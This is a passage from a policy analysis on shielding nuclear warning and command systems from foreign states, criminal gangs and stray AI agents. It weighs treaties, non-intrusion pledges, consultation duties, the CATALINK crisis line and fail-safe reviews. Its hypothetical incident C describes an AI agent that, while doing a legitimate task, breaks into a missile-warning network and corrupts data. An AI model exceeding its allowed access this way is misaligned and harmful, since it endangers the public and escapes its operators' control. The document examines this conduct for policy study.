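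The treaties against nuclear terrorism and cybercrime would still do little during a cyberattack that makes false missiles appear on a warning screen. A treaty might have made Russia's obligations clearer after the Colonial Pipeline attack, but it would not have cut the eight-month wait for arrests to minutes. The cybercrime conventions also do not explicitly require a government to interrupt an ongoing attack on another country.

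The prospect of prison might deter some gangs from attacking military networks. Criminals who want a ransom have good reason to attack a hospital or a factory instead, because those victims are less likely to respond with military force. But a four-year sentence is unlikely to deter terrorists who hope for a nuclear war.

Even a victim state that had the hackers in custody might hesitate to try them. Prosecutors would have to prove how the hackers got into the warning system, and defence lawyers would want to examine the evidence. The government could settle for a lesser charge, or none, to keep those details out of court.

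### Officers of another state

In incident A, the actions of an outside state's officers would meet the definition of illegal access, and the cybercrime conventions, unlike the nuclear ones, do not exclude armed forces. But Article 60(2) of the UN convention preserves states' other rights under international law, which include immunity. One country's courts generally cannot try another state. Officials also have immunity for acts they perform on the state's behalf, although lawyers disagree about whether this immunity protects those who secretly commit crimes on foreign territory.

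The officers would be hard to arrest in any case, because they can work from their own country and their government is unlikely to extradite them for carrying out its orders. In 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking American companies, and China did not hand them over. An indictment can still serve a diplomatic purpose by setting out evidence that makes an accusation more credible.

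The evidence rules may help the innocent rival more. If the attacker routed its false data through computers in the rival's territory, the rival could preserve the records and show that someone abroad controlled the computers. Article 40(4) of the UN convention lets the rival's authorities send such information without waiting for a request. This could help clear the rival's name within days, if the victim trusted records from its main suspect.

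### An agent without intent

In Incident C, one person runs the company, another gave the agent its task and perhaps a third designed it, but none of them intended it to enter a warning system. This makes prosecution difficult because every hacking offence in both conventions requires intent. The agent's choices don't count as intent, since criminal law applies to people and companies.

Anjum and Abdalla point out that the UN convention is technologically neutral, so using AI neither creates a new crime nor excuses an existing one. Someone who told an agent to break into the network would be as guilty as someone who did it by hand, but someone who asked only for a summary of satellite prices would not be, even if the agent took the same route into the same computers.

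Countries can define intent differently. The UN convention leaves it to national law to describe offences and defences, and the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2001) helps explain the Budapest text but is not an authoritative interpretation of it. In some legal systems, a person who foresees a harmful result and accepts it is considered to have intended it. In those countries, a company that released its AI agents knowing that they sometimes broke into networks might be at risk of criminal liability. After the breach of Australia's Medicare portal, OpenAI in particular would find it harder to claim that it had not foreseen such break-ins.

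Other countries have made a conviction less likely. Azerbaijan will punish illegal access under the UN convention only if the offender got past security measures with a dishonest or criminal purpose. Such limits are justified because they protect researchers who look for security flaws without meaning harm. They would also protect the company in incident C.

Charging the company instead of its employees may not help. Article 18 of the UN convention requires states to hold companies liable, with fines or other penalties, for taking part in the listed offences, so it doesn't apply if no one has committed an offence. Article 12 of the Budapest Convention also covers poor supervision, but only where that allowed someone working for the company to commit a crime for the company's benefit.

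China's proposals for the protocol include a lower standard. Providers of advertising, technical support and payment services could be liable if they "should have known" that criminals were using them. That would cover some careless companies, but it concerns services that help other people commit crimes. When an AI agent accidentally enters a warning network while doing legitimate work, no criminal is using the service.

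If the company leaves the agent connected after discovering the intrusion, it can no longer say that the access was unintentional. It therefore has a strong reason to switch the agent off, but neither convention requires it to warn the country whose data the agent has corrupted. Its lawyers might well advise against a warning, since the message could become evidence of what the company knew and when.

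## Proposals to protect nuclear command from outside interference

Of four proposals for protecting nuclear command systems, only national fail-safe reviews would help against all three of the possible intruders: foreign states, criminal gangs and stray AI agents. A country can conduct these reviews without any other country's agreement. The other proposals are a pledge between rivals to stay out of each other's systems, a duty to consult before retaliating, and a crisis line for all nuclear-armed states. These could not stop an outsider who had not agreed to them, but they could make the victim less likely to blame the wrong country.

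The proposals belong to a wider debate about what human control of nuclear weapons means in practice. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who used to direct the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, argued in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026) that the greatest danger may come from AI "shaping what commanders believe to be true", more than from AI with authority over the weapons. Two weeks before the September summit, he said he hoped Trump and Xi would begin to turn the 2024 promise of human control into concrete measures. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) similarly argued in November that security agreements must turn the principle into operational safeguards. Those safeguards would have to address outsiders who corrupt warning data, among other threats.

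### A pledge to stay out of each other's systems

The most detailed proposal for a pledge came from a joint project that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington research institute, and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies started in 2017. *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (Levite, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) considers whether the United States and China could promise not to conduct any cyber intrusion, whether for spying or sabotage, into the core of each other's NC3. It describes three versions of the promise and a time limit that the governments could add to any of them.

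| Version | What each government would do | What it would have to reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Shared description | Stay out of agreed categories, such as command posts, early-warning satellites and their power supplies | What kinds of equipment it considers core |
| National lists | Stay out of the systems the other side names | The systems on its own list |
| Notice of trespass | Take extreme care, and withdraw or explain itself if told that it has entered a core system | Nothing in advance, but each notice reveals an intrusion |
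| Peacetime limit | Keep one of these promises until fighting begins | Depends on the version |

The Chinese experts generally welcomed the idea. They believed the United States was able and willing to penetrate Chinese command systems, and thought a pledge would reduce the pressure on China to build more weapons and keep them on higher alert. Most of the Americans found it inadvisable or impractical. They assumed China would be the one to start a war, and did not want to give up a way to limit its ability to escalate.

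The peacetime limit only partly addresses this. Hackers usually have to get into a network long before they use that access, so a government that stayed out until fighting began might not have access when it wanted it.

Espionage gives governments another reason to refuse. Information from inside a rival's command system could reveal whether the rival is preparing to strike, and few governments would willingly give that up. But an intruder can often use the same access to spy or to attack, and the victim cannot tell which he intends. Governments could give up this one method and keep watching each other with satellites and human sources. Giving it up would be a considerable loss in calm times, but in a crisis the victim's fear could easily harm the spying country more than the information helped it.

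Neither country could verify that the other was complying, because a successful intrusion goes unnoticed. The notice-of-trespass version is least affected by this problem, because it covers only intrusions that the victim has found. Levite and colleagues also suggest a smaller step, in which both governments declare that only the authority who can order nuclear use may order an attack on NC3, including by cyber means. Nobody could verify that either, but each government would have its own reasons to keep a junior unit from starting a nuclear crisis.

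Shared networks pose a more practical problem for a pledge. The Pentagon plans to integrate its nuclear and conventional command systems, according to the Arms Control Association. A pledge covering every shared network would put much of a rival's military off limits, which neither side would accept, while one covering only dedicated nuclear systems might leave out the radar in the test incidents.

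Common Dreams (2023) quoted a study of American and Russian systems that described modernisation as an opportunity to separate nuclear systems from civilian and conventional ones. Separating them would make a pledge much easier to write, but the Pentagon plans to integrate them more closely.

A promise not to attack strategic satellites might avoid the problem because, as Levite and colleagues point out, it would not require either side to say where its NC3 begins and ends. According to RSIS (2025), satellites that serve NC3 are few and mostly belong to the United States, Russia and China, so losing any of them would seriously harm warning and communications. The promise could be selective, for instance by banning spoofing but allowing jamming. This distinction suits missile warning because a blank screen is less likely than a false missile track to make officers think an attack has begun.

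The newest proposals are narrower. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026) presents an American view by Melanie Sisson of Brookings and a Chinese view by Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University. According to AsiaOne, Sisson wants humans to keep sole authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's NC3 or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wants a red line against AI attacking nuclear command systems autonomously, and protection for energy, finance and health care.

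As reported, both proposals restrict only what a machine may do by itself, so an officer could still order an intrusion. That makes them easier for an intelligence service to accept than the 2021 pledge, but less reassuring to a country that might be targeted. Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because without one the two governments could use the term to justify very different amounts of autonomy.

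### What a promise between rivals does about outsiders

A pledge between the United States and China would not bind Russia, a ransomware gang or an AI company. But it could reduce the risk of either country mistaking a third party's intrusion for the other's, which Levite and colleagues list as one of its benefits.

Suppose, for illustration, that American defenders have found ten intrusions into their command networks over several years, eight by Chinese spies and two by outsiders. When they find another, they might reasonably start with an 80 per cent probability that China is responsible. If a pledge led China to cut its intrusions to two over a similar period while outsiders again made two, that starting probability would fall to 50 per cent. Evidence from the particular case would then raise or lower it.

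The calculation works only if the Americans believe that China has cut back. If they think its hackers have just become harder to detect, they will stay at about 80 per cent, so the lack of verification weakens the pledge here too.

A pledge could backfire by making intrusions more alarming. Officials who find a Chinese spy in a command network may now treat it as ordinary espionage. After a pledge, they might see the same intrusion as a deliberate breach and a sign that China was preparing for war. An outsider who convincingly forged Chinese traces would then cause more alarm than before. In the cyberattack on the 2018 Winter Olympics, for example, the attackers planted metadata imitating North Korean malware, and investigators eventually traced the operation to Russian actors. The notice-of-trespass version reduces this danger because the accused country can reply before anyone concludes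 that it has broken the pledge.

The pledge would therefore help most in incident A, where an outside state poses as the rival. In incidents B and C, it would help only if the victim suspected its rival, which might well happen. It would not give a gang or a company any reason to stay out.

Levite and colleagues propose a separate commitment under which each government would exercise effective control over third parties that act under its direction, operate from its territory or use capabilities it has developed, and over allies it can influence. This would cover a gang based in the United States or China, and arguably an American or Chinese company whose AI agent had acted outside its instructions. The American experts thought the commitment would be a meaningful gesture from China. The Chinese experts doubted that it was politically feasible at the time, although both groups agreed that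 third parties were extremely destabilising.

### Consultation before retaliation

A duty to consult would require a government that found an intruder of uncertain origin to ask the suspected state about it before retaliating. The idea combines parts of two proposals. Under the notice-of-trespass version of the pledge, a wrongly suspected country could help identify the real intruder. Jiang's proposal includes a military hotline, over which one government could tell the other that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. A duty to consult would add to both proposals a ban on retaliating until the suspected state has had a chance to answer. It would also go further than the American–Russian agreement of 1971, which requires only a notice.

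One objection to a duty to wait is that a guilty rival would use the time to deny responsibility while its hackers disabled more of the command system. The victim might then fear losing the ability to use its nuclear weapons, and Levite and colleagues describe that fear as one way a cyber operation could lead to nuclear war. A duty to wait might also weaken deterrence. The United States has said that it would consider any means at its disposal in response to cyber aggression, which could conceivably include a nuclear response to an attack on NC3.

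A duty to consult the suspected attacker before retaliating would delay a response without preventing it. A state with backup command posts and several ways to send orders could still retaliate after a few hours, and other countries already worry that Washington might retaliate before it has reliably identified the attacker. The duty would need an exception for a missile attack confirmed by two independent kinds of sensor, since nobody could expect a president to consult the country whose missiles were landing. Without such confirmation, the state would be retaliating for a cyber intrusion and could wait until the next day to do so.

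It is less clear that anyone would reply. AsiaOne cites Carla Freeman of the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies, who notes that Chinese officials refused to take American calls during the spy balloon incident of February 2023. She says nobody in the Chinese system wants to communicate with Washington until the top leadership has agreed on a response, which "may take days if not longer".

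The balloon was Chinese, so Beijing had something awkward to explain. It would have more reason to answer the telephone if someone had framed it. But a slow chain of command would delay even an innocent government's reply, so a duty to consult would need to include a time limit on the victim's wait. Washington might tolerate a twelve-hour wait, but Beijing might need longer to reply. The two governments could ease this problem by letting a duty officer send a holding reply, saying only that China had received the question and was checking. Jiang's message about an operation "still under investigation" could serve the same purpose.

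This proposal would do the most good in incident A. It would also help in incident C if the suspected government asked its AI companies to check their records and one of them found the agent. In incident B, the accused government might know something about the gang, particularly if the attack had passed through its networks. But if the victim did not think to ask the gang's home country, it would get no help from that country.

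### CATALINK, a crisis line for every nuclear-armed state

Several pairs of nuclear-armed states have no communication line over which their leaders or militaries could consult each other. CATALINK is a design for a communication system that all nine nuclear-armed states could use. It came out of meetings at Stanford's Hoover Institution in 2019, and the Nautilus Institute's *LAST CHANCE* (2020) described it. The Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit organisation in California, runs the project.

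The Institute for Security and Technology's *The CATALINK Brief* (2026) describes a communication system with three parts. A leader types a text message on a simple device called the Puck. The Broker, which connects the Puck to the networks, chooses a route for the message. One possible route is the ROCCS, an always-on mesh network in which messages can pass through many different points. It uses several radio frequencies and other channels so that it can keep working if some fail. The system is meant to deliver messages within minutes, even during a war.

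Before two leaders can exchange messages, their representatives have to meet in person and exchange encryption keys. This would help in incident A, because an outside state that had posed as the rival in a computer network might also try to fake the rival's denial, which would be difficult without the keys. Nine countries form 36 pairs, and each pair that wanted to talk would need to exchange keys before a crisis. India and China, for example, could do this in an afternoon once they had agreed to it.

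Because governments have good reason to be wary of a communications device designed by foreigners, the Institute for Security and Technology's *About CATALINK* proposes that each country build its own equipment from parts it trusts. The code is public and deliberately simple. The designers plan to use mathematical proofs to limit errors, and they would invite outside experts from around the world to try to break in. CATALINK would stay separate from NC3, although the Puck and the Broker would need connections to a few national systems.

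The project's American origin may matter too. Its supporters compare it with the Advanced Encryption Standard, which an American agency chose through an open international competition and which is now used worldwide. Switzerland and Germany support the project politically and financially, and will do so through 2027, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. Neither country has nuclear weapons, and the project's own brief says it will need support from most, and ideally all, of the states that do.

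Freeman's criticism is harder to address, because a better device does not make a government respond. The Institute for Security and Technology itself lists mutual distrust first among the problems with existing hotlines. Still, a country could join the system without giving up any weapons, and the system could be useful even if only some nuclear-armed states adopted it. It would add most for pairs like China and India, and least for the United States and Russia, which already have a hotline, though it might serve them as a backup. In *Lost Signals*, Murphy (2026) asks whether leaders can still trust hotlines built in response to the 1962 crisis.

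CATALINK would help in all three incidents once a government knew what to say. In incident C, a leader could use it to tell every affected country at once that a company's agent was responsible, whereas the American and Chinese AI channel reaches only one other government. Like that channel, CATALINK would still depend on the company reporting promptly and on someone passing the message to the warning officers.

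### Fail-safe reviews

In a fail-safe review, a country examines its own nuclear weapons and command systems for ways a fault, a mistake or an intruder could cause a launch. In November 2021, former senator Sam Nunn and former energy secretary Ernest Moniz called on President Biden to do more to prevent an accidental launch. The defence authorisation act for 2022 then required the Pentagon to conduct a fail-safe review, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Reducing Cyber Risks to Nuclear Weapons* (2023). The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* now calls for every country with nuclear weapons to conduct new reviews that take account of AI.

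In the test incidents, reviewers would trace a radar reading from the dish to the officer's screen. They might find that a contractor can reach one link from an office network, or that a program merges two sensors' data before officers can compare them. The owner could isolate the link to make an intrusion less likely, and show officers the original readings on a separate display so that they could recover from one. Neither repair depends on who the intruder is, so the reviews would help in all three incidents. A victim that quickly recognised false data would also have less need to work out whom to blame.

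Such a review may be impossible to complete. Levite and colleagues consider it practically impossible to understand fully how vulnerable an NC3 system is. These systems combine old and new equipment and depend on less secure ones, and the people who run them rarely talk to those who conduct cyber operations. But an incomplete review can still find serious flaws and bring the two groups together. Much remained unexamined in 2013, when the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, warned that most American nuclear systems had not had an end-to-end assessment against the most capable attackers.

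Another gap is that a review limited to NC3 would not cover AI in conventional intelligence and decision-support systems, to which Shanahan's argument also applies. Such a review would have missed the language model that produced the false report about a Chinese ship in 2026. Reviewers would have to include these systems, which would make an already difficult job much larger.

Even defensive improvements can worry a rival. One Chinese participant in the Carnegie project said that China would see a threat in any resilience measure meant to offset the other side's nuclear capability, but was happy to encourage system isolation, secure supply chains and backups. Most of the measures that protect best against outsiders are of the second kind, so a government could announce them in general terms without causing much alarm.

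Defense One's *How Cyber Ops Increase the Risk of Accidental Nuclear War* (2021) recommends that independent "red teams", people who look for flaws in a plan, assess a government's sensitive cyber operations before they begin. The teams would consider whether a cyber weapon might spread further than intended, for instance from a conventional network into a nuclear one. China and the United States could each start doing this without waiting for the other.

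### What Beijing and Washington might accept

Perry World House thinks measures on AI and nuclear weapons may have better prospects than traditional arms control, because concern about AI has already led to some cooperation while nuclear treaties have lapsed. Its researchers have started a project to find proposals that Beijing, different political leaders in Washington and the other nuclear powers might accept. They note that governments find it easy to disavow an algorithm that launches missiles by itself, but have not yet formally committed to renouncing one.

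Perry World House disputes the common objection that AI changes too quickly for any agreement to last. It argues that armed forces absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement reached now would cover systems that will keep changing for years, not just months. It also sees the role of private companies as an advantage, because their testing standards are partly public and so easier to cite in an agreement than a secret military programme. Both arguments are stronger for software that armed forces buy than for a commercial agent that gets into a command network from outside, because that agent can change with the company's next release.

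Neither the US nor the Chinese government had publicly endorsed the Brookings proposals when they were published. According to The News International, Trump has warned that broad restraints could give China an advantage, while Beijing sees many American technology controls as attempts to preserve American dominance. Still, Lonergan points out that China recognised the risk of strategic miscalculation in its 2021 position paper on military AI. The same department of China's foreign ministry also handles both AI and nuclear weapons, whereas several agencies handle AI in Washington.

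In the Carnegie project, the Chinese experts wanted a promise against intrusion and doubted the commitment to control third parties, while the American experts wanted the commitment and doubted the promise. A limited deal could combine the two, with both countries promising to leave early-warning satellites alone and to act against hackers on their territory who interfere with the other's command systems. The first promise would make an outsider's attack easier to recognise in incident A, and the second would give the victim a commitment to invoke in incidents B and C.

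Positions may have changed since 2021, though. The Chinese experts said that year that China was not inclined to conduct cyber operations against American NC3, partly because they doubted that it could do so effectively. If China's hackers have become more capable since, Beijing would now give up more by promising not to conduct such operations.
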